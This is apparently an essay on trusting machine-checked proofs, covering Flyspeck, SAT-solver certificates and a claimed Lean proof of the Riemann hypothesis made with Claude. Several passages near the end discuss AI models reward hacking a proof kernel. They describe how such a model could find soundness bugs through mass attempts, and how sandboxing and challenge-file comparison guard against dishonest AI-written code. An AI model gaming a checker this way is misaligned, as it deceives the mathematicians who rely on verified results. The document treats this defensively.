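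The text part of the proof takes about five hours to check on a laptop. The new proof has 18,762 tame graphs, and a verified program shows that the list is complete by going through two billion candidates in a few hours. Ruling those graphs out takes 43,078 linear programs, which HOL Light checks in about 15 hours. Verifying the nearly 1,000 inequalities, which were cut into more than 23,000 pieces, took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud computers in the summer of 2014. Ordinary code does the same job in about ten hours, but HOL Light is slower because it has to prove every addition and multiplication as a theorem. A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated the calculation that October and got identical results.

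For the linear programs, the team used a method that saves time and reduces how much software must be trusted. Suppose the conditions are x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0. An ordinary program, which may have bugs, searches for multipliers that expose a contradiction. Here it finds that adding 0.704 times the first condition to the second gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. But because x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0, the left side is at least 8.52. The kernel only has to do the multiplication and the addition. Bad multipliers would have produced no contradiction, and the proof would have stalled.

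While formalizing the proof, the team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious error was in the main estimate, the hardest argument in the original text. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) corrects it. The team found a bug in the old program that generated the tame graphs. By luck, the 1998 calculation never reached the faulty lines, so its list was right, but the same bug made an early draft of the new proof miss two graphs.

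These findings show that the referees were right to be strongly convinced that the approach was essentially correct. But their 99 percent certainty was too high for the manuscript itself, because the main estimate contained an error they had not found in four years of work.

Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer classified the tame graphs in Isabelle, and the rest of the formal proof is in HOL Light. The HOL Light proof assumes their theorem, using a statement translated by hand from Isabelle. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, calls this translation the weakest link in the project. It involves no mathematical reasoning, so a careful person can compare the two versions line by line, but no kernel has checked it.

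### What a reader still has to survey

Here is the statement that the formal proof establishes, in ordinary notation. A packing V is a set of points in space, the centers of the balls, such that any two points less than 2 apart are the same point. For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of points of V within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

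This is the Kepler conjecture because the formula limits the packing's density, which is the volume of the balls divided by the volume of the container. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the density is roughly the number of points divided by r³. By the formula, that is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the container grows. The team kept measure theory out of the statement so that readers would have fewer definitions to look up. They also added a formal theorem confirming that the symbols have their usual meaning, for example that the number called pi equals the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …).

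A skeptic can read all of this in an afternoon, and a 500-line kernel in perhaps a few days. With a formal proof, someone who wants to know the theorem for themselves can survey the statement and the checker instead of 300 pages and forty thousand lines of code. This removes most of the practical reason for demanding surveyable proofs, which is that readers catch mistakes.

Formal verification does not make the proof surveyable, because the reader must still trust the machine's check of billions of inferences. In Bassler's terms, the proof remains locally unsurveyable. Whether anyone can grasp it as a whole depends on what its makers write besides the code. Hales published a book that explains the argument for human readers and gives each lemma a seven-letter tag that also appears in the formal scripts. The tag OUIJTWY, for example, marks the lemma that the two acute angles of a right triangle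 add up to π/2. A reader can follow the plan in the book and rely on the kernel's check for any lemma they do not want to work through.

### Whether the trust has only moved

Some of Mackenzie's skeptics asked more bluntly why anyone should trust Coq to check Gonthier's proof. Readers of the 2005 proof still have to trust a program, as readers of the 1976 proof did.

Hales admits that there is a regress but calls it manageable. A kernel of 500 lines would contain about five bugs at the rate he gives for commercial software, and probably none at the rate he gives for the best code ever written, so small size alone is not enough. He also reports that users of the leading proof assistants had found about three to five bugs in each over 15 to 20 years. A bug was found in Lean's kernel in 2026.

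But a bug in a kernel does damage only if some proof depends on it. In 2008 Hales knew of only one proof that had been withdrawn because of a bug in a theorem prover, a 1995 claim about a problem in algebra, and he did not rank that prover among the best. A kernel runs on everything its users write, so its bugs have many more chances to be found than those in a program written for one theorem, which runs on one set of inputs and may never be read by anyone but its author. Using a kernel therefore does more than move the trust from one program to a similar one.

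Users can also run the proof through a second checker. Mark Adams, a member of the Flyspeck team, exported the main part of the proof from HOL Light to HOL Zero, a separate program that uses the same logic, and HOL Zero accepted it. Agreement between programs is much stronger evidence here than it was for the plane of order 10, because a false theorem would get through only if both kernels wrongly accepted the same faulty steps. A second kernel cannot catch a wrong definition, since it receives the same statement as the first, so people have to read the definitions to find such errors.

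Formal proof still requires some trust in physical things, as both Hales and Gonthier accept. Hales writes that no computer can give philosophical certainty, and compares our confidence in a formal proof to our confidence in the measured value of Planck's constant. Gonthier replies that anyone who turns back a page of a paper proof relies on the ink not having changed. The comparison shows that traditional proofs need such trust too, but it is a weaker defense of the kernel, because a computer has to perform billions of operations correctly, while ink only has to stay where it is. The experience that Tymoczko said we rely on now concerns one small, heavily used program instead of forty thousand lines of code that almost nobody had read.

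All this assumes that the people who write the proof are not trying to get a false proof past the kernel. Adams advised auditors of formal proofs to assume malice and not argue that an innocent error would be improbable. This advice was a precaution for the Kepler proof, which had 22 named authors, most of them with reputations to lose. It matters more when the author is a program that has learned to produce whatever the checker will accept.

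## The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem and its 200-terabyte certificate

Gonthier and Hales formalized arguments that people had already worked out, but nobody had worked out an argument for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A SAT solver did nearly all the reasoning, and the proof is the log it produced. A much smaller problem of the same kind can be solved by hand with the same sort of steps.

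### Two colors for the numbers 1 to 5

Color each of the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue, and try to avoid three numbers of the same color with x + y = z. The numbers x and y may be equal, so 1 + 1 = 2 counts. Suppose 1 is red. (If it is blue, exchange the two colors throughout.) Everything else is then forced:

1. 1 + 1 = 2, so 2 must be blue.
2. 2 + 2 = 4, so 4 must be red.
3. 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 and 4 are both red, so 3 must be blue.
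4. 1 + 4 = 5, so 5 cannot be red, and 2 + 3 = 5, so 5 cannot be blue.

If each number from 1 to 5 is colored red or blue, some solution of a + b = c has all three numbers in the same color (a and b may be equal). Coloring 1 to 4 red, blue, blue, red avoids this. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) uses this example to introduce a theorem that Issai Schur published in 1917, which states that for any number of colors, there is a largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be colored without such a solution. That n is 4 for two colors, 13 for three and 44 for four.

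### The Pythagorean version

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem replaces x + y = z with a² + b² = c². According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 in the 1980s for an answer. Triples such as 3, 4, 5 are much rarer than sums, so a coloring can go much further before a single-color triple becomes unavoidable. In 2008 Joshua Cooper and Chris Poirel colored the numbers up to 1,344 with a custom program and hundreds of hours of computing. Cooper and Ralph Overstreet later reached 7,664. No theorem like Schur's guaranteed that there was a limit.

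Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that the numbers up to 7,824 can be colored with two colors so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. No such coloring exists for all whole numbers, because it would include a coloring of the first 7,825.

A computer can check the coloring up to 7,824 in about a second by going through the triples. The 200 terabytes are the evidence for the other half of the result, that every possible coloring up to 7,825 fails.

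### Turning the problem into a formula

A SAT solver works only with variables that are true or false, so Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each Pythagorean triple gives two conditions, called clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the first clause is "3 is red or 4 is red or 5 is red", and the second is "3 is blue or 4 is blue or 5 is blue". A coloring avoids triples of one color exactly when it satisfies every clause. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, which give 18,944 clauses. Only seven of those triples include 7,825.

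They then simplified the formula by removing any triple containing a number that occurs in no other triple. Such a triple can be ignored because that number can take whichever color is needed once the other two are colored. Removing it may leave another number in only one triple, so the step can be repeated. This cut the problem to 3,745 numbers and 7,336 triples. They also fixed 2,520, the number that occurs most often, as red, since swapping the colors in any solution gives another solution.

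That still leaves 2³⁷⁴⁴ colorings, a number with 1,128 digits, so no computer could try them one at a time. The solver instead sets the color of one number and follows the forced consequences. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is blue as well, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². When the consequences contradict each other, the solver finds which earlier choices caused the contradiction, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and goes back. One contradiction can therefore rule out a huge number of colorings. CNRS News reports that Microsoft tests device drivers with the same kind of algorithm and that Intel uses it to verify microprocessors.

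### Cube-and-conquer

Even a good solver could not have handled the whole formula in one run, so Heule and colleagues split it using a method called cube-and-conquer. A cube is a list of assumptions made together, such as "this number is red and that one is blue". For two numbers x and y, three possible cubes are: x is red; x is blue and y is red; x is blue and y is blue. Every coloring falls under one of them, so if the solver shows that the formula cannot be satisfied under any of the three, no valid coloring exists.

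The method is a proof by cases, and a careless split produces cases that are each about as hard as the original problem. A separate program, called a look-ahead solver, therefore chooses the splits. It tries each candidate number in both colors, follows the consequences, and measures how much the formula shrinks. It then splits on a number for which both colors shrink the formula a lot. Once the cases are simple enough, an ordinary solver solves them.

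The first round of splitting produced exactly one million cases, with between 12 and 49 assumptions each, and took about 1,000 seconds on a single processor core. The look-ahead program then split these cases into billions of smaller ones. Splitting took 21,900 processor-hours and solving 13,200. The whole job took about two days on 800 cores of a supercomputer at the University of Texas.

The choice of measure greatly affected the computing time. Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take about 300,000 processor-hours with the program's default settings, and they cut this to 35,000 by tuning the settings by hand. The measure they tuned came from research on randomly generated formulas, which the Pythagorean formulas resemble. Apart from the list of triples, the solution used almost no number theory.

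### What the certificate records

As in the later search for the order-10 plane, the solver also wrote a certificate, so that nobody would have to trust its code. The certificate lists the clauses the solver added along the way.

The certificate for the numbers 1 to 5 needs only two lines. The first adds the clause "1 is blue". To check it, a program assumes that 1 is red and follows the forced steps until they contradict each other at 5, so 1 must be blue. The second line is the empty clause, which no coloring can satisfy because it has no options. To check it, the program starts with 1 as blue and follows the same steps with the colors exchanged, which again leads to a contradiction. Since the empty clause follows from the formula, the formula has no solution.

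The checking program accepts a clause if assuming its opposite leads to a contradiction, regardless of how the solver found the clause. It doesn't have to search, because the solver has already found the useful clauses. Some lines of a certificate delete clauses that later steps no longer need, which saves memory. Others add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. Heule and colleagues needed such lines to justify coloring 2,520 red.

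For each of the million cases, the certificate derives a clause stating that at least one of the case's assumptions is false. A final part derives the empty clause from these clauses. This shows that the list of cases is complete, because a coloring outside all the cases would satisfy all million clauses.

The certificate came to almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced it to 14 terabytes, still too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published only the list of cases, which takes up 68 gigabytes. The list gives directions for repeating the search by the same route rather than a shorter proof, and anyone who uses it needs about 13,000 processor-hours to rebuild the certificate and another 16,000 to check it. Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "from a human point of view, a giant heap of random information".

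### A checker with a proof of its own

The program that checked the certificate had not itself been proved correct, though it was unlikely to share a bug with the solver because different people wrote the two programs. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) verified the certificate with a checker that had been proved correct.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues first made the certificate easier to check. The original lists the added clauses but not the earlier clauses that lead to each clash, so the checker has to search for them. The new format lists those earlier clauses in the order in which to use them, and a checker for it fits into 25 lines of Python. They then wrote a checker in the proof assistant Coq and proved that whenever it accepts, the formula has no solution. The theorem holds whatever data the checker receives, so nobody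 has to trust the solver or the program that converts the certificate.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues used Coq to translate their verified code into an ordinary programming language and ran the result on a supercomputer in Denmark. Running it in Coq's kernel, as Gonthier did for the four color theorem, would have been far too slow. Rebuilding the certificate took 508 processor-days, and converting it into 389 terabytes of files took 871. Checking that all million cases are impossible took 2,608 processor-days, or about seven years on one processor, and checking that the cases cover every coloring took twelve minutes.

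They concluded that they had verified the theorem "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". Nobody had yet proved that the formula matches the problem about whole numbers. If the program that wrote the formula had left out a triple, the result would still stand, since fewer conditions only make coloring easier. But if it had added a triple that is not Pythagorean, such as 3, 4, 6, the formula could have been unsolvable even though a coloring existed.

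The program that wrote the formula had only 19 lines, so a careful reader could rule such mistakes out. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp ruled them out formally in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture* (2017). They stated the problem in Coq, had Coq generate the formula, and proved that a coloring of all the whole numbers would satisfy it. The full account, *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2019), also covers the simplification and the division into cases. The whole development is under 2,000 lines long.

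The formal proof does not cover the translation from Coq into the ordinary programming language, or show that the team ran the checker on every case. Coq proves that the theorem holds if all the formulas are unsolvable, but it did not go through the list. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the run with the files on the University of Southern Denmark's website. This requires about 70 gigabytes of downloads and room for about 400 terabytes of proof files, though these can be made and checked in batches.

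### Schur number five

The next large result again concerned x + y = z, this time with five colors. People had known since 1994 how to color the numbers up to 160, and Heule showed in 2017 that no coloring exists up to 161. His formula has five variables for each number, one for each color. Since the colors are interchangeable, every coloring comes in 120 versions, and he added clauses that keep only one of them.

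Heule used cube-and-conquer with a new way of choosing the splits, which produced 10,330,615 cases. The computation took just over 14 processor-years but finished in less than three days because 2,400 copies of the solver ran at once. The certificate is more than two petabytes (2,000 terabytes), about ten times the size of the Pythagorean one when both are in the same format. Converting and checking it took 36 processor-years.

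This time the checker was already formally verified, in the theorem prover ACL2. Heule concluded that people can now validate any result from a SAT solver, however large, with highly trustworthy tools. He left the encoding unverified, arguing that a dozen lines of simple code can generate the formula. That seems reasonable for Schur numbers, where the formula follows the definition almost word for word, but not for problems whose encoding requires some mathematics.

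Heule thought that six colors might be beyond any computational method and suggested the "weak" Schur problem as a more realistic target. In this variant, x and y must be different, so 1 + 1 = 2 no longer counts. Since the 1950s, the conjectured limit for five colors has been 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a draft by Fred Rowley, marked August 2025, whose title claims that the limit exceeds 200. A valid coloring of that length would refute the conjecture and could be checked with a few lines of code. Proving the exact limit would be much harder, because it would require ruling out every longer coloring.

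### The empty hexagon

In 1932 Esther Klein noticed that among any five points in the plane, no three on a line, some four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, one without dents. Paul Erdős later asked about empty shapes, which have none of the other points inside. Every set of ten points contains an empty convex pentagon, but there are arbitrarily large sets without an empty convex heptagon. The question stayed open for hexagons until 2006, when Tobias Gerken and Carlos Nicolás independently proved that every large enough set contains an empty one. Gerken showed that 1,717 points are enough. Mark Overmars had found a set of 29 points without an empty convex hexagon.

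Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that any 30 points with no three on a line include six that form an empty convex hexagon. Thirty points can lie in infinitely many positions, so they reduced the problem to finitely many facts. They numbered the points from left to right and gave each set of three points a variable, 4,060 in all, that records whether the third point lies above or below the line through the first two. These facts alone determine whether a triangle is empty and whether six points form a convex hexagon. The formula also allows some patterns that no real points can produce, but the proof still holds because the solver ruled those out too.

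With the first encoding, the job would have taken about 1,000 processor-years. Better encodings and a better division into cases cut this to about two. With the same methods, it took 8.53 seconds to prove that any 17 points contain a convex hexagon, empty or not. The same result had taken 1,500 processor-hours in 2006.

Heule and Scheucher call their starting formula the "trusted encoding" because they gave no formally checked proof that it matches the geometry. Such a proof matters more here than for Pythagorean triples, since the link between points and formula depends on several geometric lemmas. Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) supplied that proof in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, using a formal framework that connects sets of points to true/false assignments. They expect the framework to help with similar problems, which should then need less new verification.

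### What people learned besides the number

The 2016 computation found the limit for Pythagorean triples, 7,825, and is also the only proof that a limit exists. For sums, Schur's theorem had already guaranteed a limit, so the computation with five colors only found its value.

It gives a partial reason for the limit as well. Once 2,520 is red, 2,304 other numbers have the same color in every valid coloring up to 7,824. Among them 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, and 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

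5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825²,

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. It is stuck for the same reason as the 5 in the small example. There, however, four short steps show why the earlier numbers must have their colors. Here, the reason that 5,180 must be red lies in the computation, and nobody has found a shorter one. The other numbers are far from fixed. In one valid coloring that Heule and colleagues found, 1,567 numbers that occur in triples could each take either color.

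The result does not cover three colors. Heule and colleagues conjecture that a limit exists for every number of colors, but the proof for two does not show how to prove this. They suggest that each number of colors may have only proofs like theirs, which might grow so fast that the general conjecture is unprovable in the usual foundations of mathematics. They call this speculation, and they leave open whether somebody will find a proof for two colors that people can read.

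Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, classify the method as brute force because the solver takes no account of what the formula is about. They contrast it with the 1976 proof of the four color theorem, whose strategy came from people. They also cite a later paper by Heule and Kullmann, who suspect that the Pythagorean result is an "alien truth", a statement short enough for people to understand but whose only proofs are too long to survey. No short proof is known, but nobody has shown that one is impossible.

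The hexagon work shows that people can learn from watching a solver. A hexagon has 20 triangles among its corners, and the first encoding required all of them to be empty. Heule and Scheucher noticed that the solver kept discarding some of these conditions as redundant, and worked out why. Suppose a convex hexagon has corners a to f in order, and triangle ace is empty. If there are points inside triangle abc, b can be replaced with the one closest to the line ac. The new triangle is empty, and the hexagon is still convex. Doing the same for d and f produces an empty hexagon, so the encoding only needs to require that triangle ace is empty. The argument is simple to follow, and it made the formula much easier to solve.

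Mathematicians can also use the number 30 without following the proof. Take 3,000 points and divide them from left to right into 100 groups of 30. Each group contains an empty hexagon, and no point of another group can lie inside it, so there are at least 100 empty hexagons. This bound grows in proportion to the number of points, and people must again work out for themselves whether the true minimum grows faster. *Visibility Sets, Empty Pentagons, and Sufficient Conditions for Hexagons* (2026) proves by hand a faster-growing bound for empty pentagons and expresses hope that its methods will help with hexagons.

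A computed answer can also discourage people from finishing written work on the same problem. *Combinatorial Geometry of Erdős–Szekeres Type Problems* (2026) mentions an earlier work whose corrected second part no longer seemed worth publishing once a computer had settled the hexagon number. One case is weak evidence of a trend, and the corrected part might have explained little. But now that the number is known to be 30, mathematicians have less reason to publish a written proof that explains little.

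## What is trusted when nobody has read the proof

The Pythagorean triples and empty hexagon problems are finite, so a solver could settle them by working through cases. The Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many numbers, so no search through them could have proved it. Alpöge's proof, as is usual for long proofs, consists of lemmas that rest on earlier lemmas. Nobody had read it when the communities around Lean announced, one day after its release, that it was correct.

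### What Riemann conjectured

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For real numbers s greater than 1, its value is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i² = −1, and a is its real part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that it equals zero elsewhere only at numbers whose real part is 1/2.

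The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for any x of at least 2,657 the error is less than √x · ln x / (8π), or about 550 when x is a million. The bounds mathematicians have proved without the hypothesis are far weaker. Thousands of published results assume that it is true.

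### What Alpöge released

Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website and, in place of a paper, an archive in 14 parts. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the archive at 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Volunteers who unpacked it counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers. The proof is about seven times as long as Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics it builds on, which has about 2.5 million lines by Hales's count and took more than 700 people nine years.

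Alpöge's note gives the mathematics only in fragments. He writes that the argument derives from a method Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method counts points using polynomials. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, if a root where it vanishes m times counts as m roots. So if a polynomial of degree D vanishes m times at every point to be counted, there are at most D/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a long chain of "theta lifts", constructions that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another.

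The work lasted from 6 October to 16 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's admission that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Maier and others report that he and Claude had drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he withheld. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he apologized for a joke about that figure, so the length of any draft is uncertain.

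### Stating the hypothesis correctly

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) to ask before believing a theorem "because it was checked in Lean". He was thinking particularly of AI-written code. The questions are whether the Lean statement matches what people mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them in turn.

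Buzzard shows how a formal statement can be wrong with a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean still compiles the definition, because defining a statement does not claim that it is true.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) reproduces Mathlib's two-line definition of the hypothesis. For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Since n starts at 0, −2(n + 1) runs through the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean assigns it one, and the hypothesis should not depend on that arbitrary value.

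A reader also has to know that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition, and it was in the library before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording of what they had to prove.

Anyone who still doubts the definition can look at a consequence instead. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,877. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality in Lean. The inequality involves only divisors, logarithms and one constant, so a mistake in the definition of the zeta function could not change its meaning.

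Most recent theorems are not so easy to state in Lean. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another open problem, that relies on over 10,000 lines of new definitions because Mathlib lacks the concepts. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

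A proof of the theorem is good evidence that the definitions leave out none of the 26 groups, but it doesn't rule out a definition that lets in too many. If somebody had defined one of the groups wrongly, the true group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a definition that was too broad would only weaken the theorem, which could still have a proof.

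### Compiling the code and matching the statement

When Lean compiles a file, it works through the file and reports any step that fails. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

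Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without error by the afternoon of the day Alpöge released it. He also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, since an altered library could change what the theorem means. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, one of them in a sandbox without network access.

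Compiling alone is weak evidence when the author may be dishonest. According to Lean's reference manual, an ordinary check protects against unfinished proofs, honest bugs in tactics, and the explicit use of "sorry", a command that stands in for a missing proof. It assumes that imported files were written honestly. Someone could write a library containing a theorem called "riemannHypothesis" after quietly changing the meaning of a word in the theorem.

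To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file, called the challenge, that states the theorem without a proof and imports only Mathlib. A tool called Comparator then compares the challenge with the submitted proof. According to its description on Reservoir, the Lean package index, the doubter controls the challenge, and the other side supplies the same theorem with a proof. A second tool, con-leche, makes the same comparison independently. Both comparisons showed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

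Comparator also rejects proofs that use unapproved axioms. Without this rule, somebody could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats equivalent statements as equal, one allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, as when they identify 1/2 with 2/4.

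### Checking the proof itself

To answer the last question, whether the proof is valid, the volunteers exported it from Lean as a plain 61.6-gigabyte file. The file contains only data, so any harmful instructions in the source code could no longer run. It is more than 3,000 times smaller than the certificate for the Pythagorean triples, and the fastest program checked it in about three minutes. These are the main results that Sutherland had published by the evening of 20 November.

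| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | compiled files | accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean, a separate version of the kernel | compiled files | accepted all 175,187, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust | exported proof | accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, a checker with a correctness proof | exported proof | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |

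Two older checkers declined the file rather than rejecting it, because they could not handle one kind of definition in it. A newer version of one of them, con-leche, then accepted it.

The sources disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported file by 21 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities list it among the programs that had. Maier reports that the run was still going on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator, which includes that run. The difference matters little for the theorem, since the same kernel had already accepted every compiled file, but it suggests that the communities announced their "full confidence" slightly before the last check had finished.

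### What remains to be trusted

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* is almost right to conclude that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs at the same time. But a proof can pass every check and prove something other than what people think, and a checker can work perfectly on a logic that is itself inconsistent.

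**What the statement means.** In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an AI model, fewer than half of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from inside the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled. Anders Hansen's group also found a mismatch between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and its Lean code.

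Even a faithful statement may leave out what people wanted to know. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether smooth fluid flows can break down. OpenAI's result uses an outside force acting on the fluid. According to Scientific American, this solves the problem as the institute wrote it but not as many experts imagine it, a difference that checking the proof with a kernel could not have revealed. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this problem because mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. But many reports called Alpöge's further theorems the "generalized Riemann hypothesis", a name that often refers to a much larger family of functions than the Dirichlet L-functions he treats.

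On 1 August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem of a soundness bug in its kernel, one that could let a false theorem through. Buzzard imagines a skeptic who points out that Lean may contain more such bugs and that AI models "reward hack", finding ways to pass a test without doing the task. An honest mathematician would hit such a bug only by accident, but a model that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever the kernel accepts could find it without anyone intending to cheat. Some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual preliminary checks, which is legitimate but leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

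As with the Kepler proof, the best protection is to run the proof through more than one kernel, and Hindustan Times notes that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages. These checkers aren't fully independent, though, because the people who wrote them worked from the same description of Lean's logic and could have misread it in the same way.

Hales considers whether the logic itself might be inconsistent. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. Set theorists responded with axioms that do not allow such a set, and type theorists with a language in which writing it down is a syntax error. Lean uses a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a form of this calculus, and a form of the calculus into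 set theory with additional axioms for very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that form of the calculus would therefore produce one in the extended set theory.

Hales reasonably finds this reassuring, since most mathematicians are already willing to rely on set theory. But Werner's result is about a logic, not a program that implements it, and the August bug was in a program. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, address both the logic and the program. They come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. One then has to trust only the soundness of set theory and the checking of that second, far shorter proof.

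According to the conditions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox works and the user has not compiled the submitted code beforehand, because that code might have tampered with the challenge file. A careless person could easily violate these conditions, but they matter less here because dozens of people worked separately and got the same file. Sutherland also published a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, so that others can confirm they are checking the same proof.

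When nobody has read a proof, any part that was not formalized has to be taken on trust. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the wrong sign. This comparison is weak evidence for Lean, because if papers with code were withdrawn at the same rate, we would expect only about two withdrawals among them, and there would be roughly a one in ten chance of seeing none. There are better arguments for formal checking. The withdrawals do show that a fluent AI-written paper can contain the kind of slip that human authors make, which is a good reason to distrust any prose version of the Riemann proof that nobody has checked against the code.

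### Whether anyone can answer for the proof

On the day of the release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could claim responsibility for the proof, or even claim to understand it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The association wants mathematical research to be independent of AI companies and fears that this way of producing proofs will excuse people from responsibility for scientific work.

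The objection about certainty is the weakest. The association wrote before most of the checks had finished, and nobody has "full certainty" about a long proof of any kind. Experts accepted Kempe's flawed argument for eleven years, and the twelve referees of the Kepler conjecture were 99 percent certain of a manuscript with an error in its main estimate. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 percent confident in the Riemann proof, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Others were still checking the code at the time, and his one reservation was whether it proved the right statement. After the checks, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". His confidence rests on programs that checked every step, whereas the Kepler referees had to extrapolate from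 the parts they could read.

Responsibility is a harder matter, because an author normally vouches that a proof is correct and also answers readers who ask why a step holds or where an idea came from. The Lean and Mathlib communities have taken on the first job. They "certify" the result in their own name, with the endorsement of the two organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, and their reputation will suffer if it is wrong. Nobody can yet answer readers' questions about the whole proof, and the association was right about that. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand.

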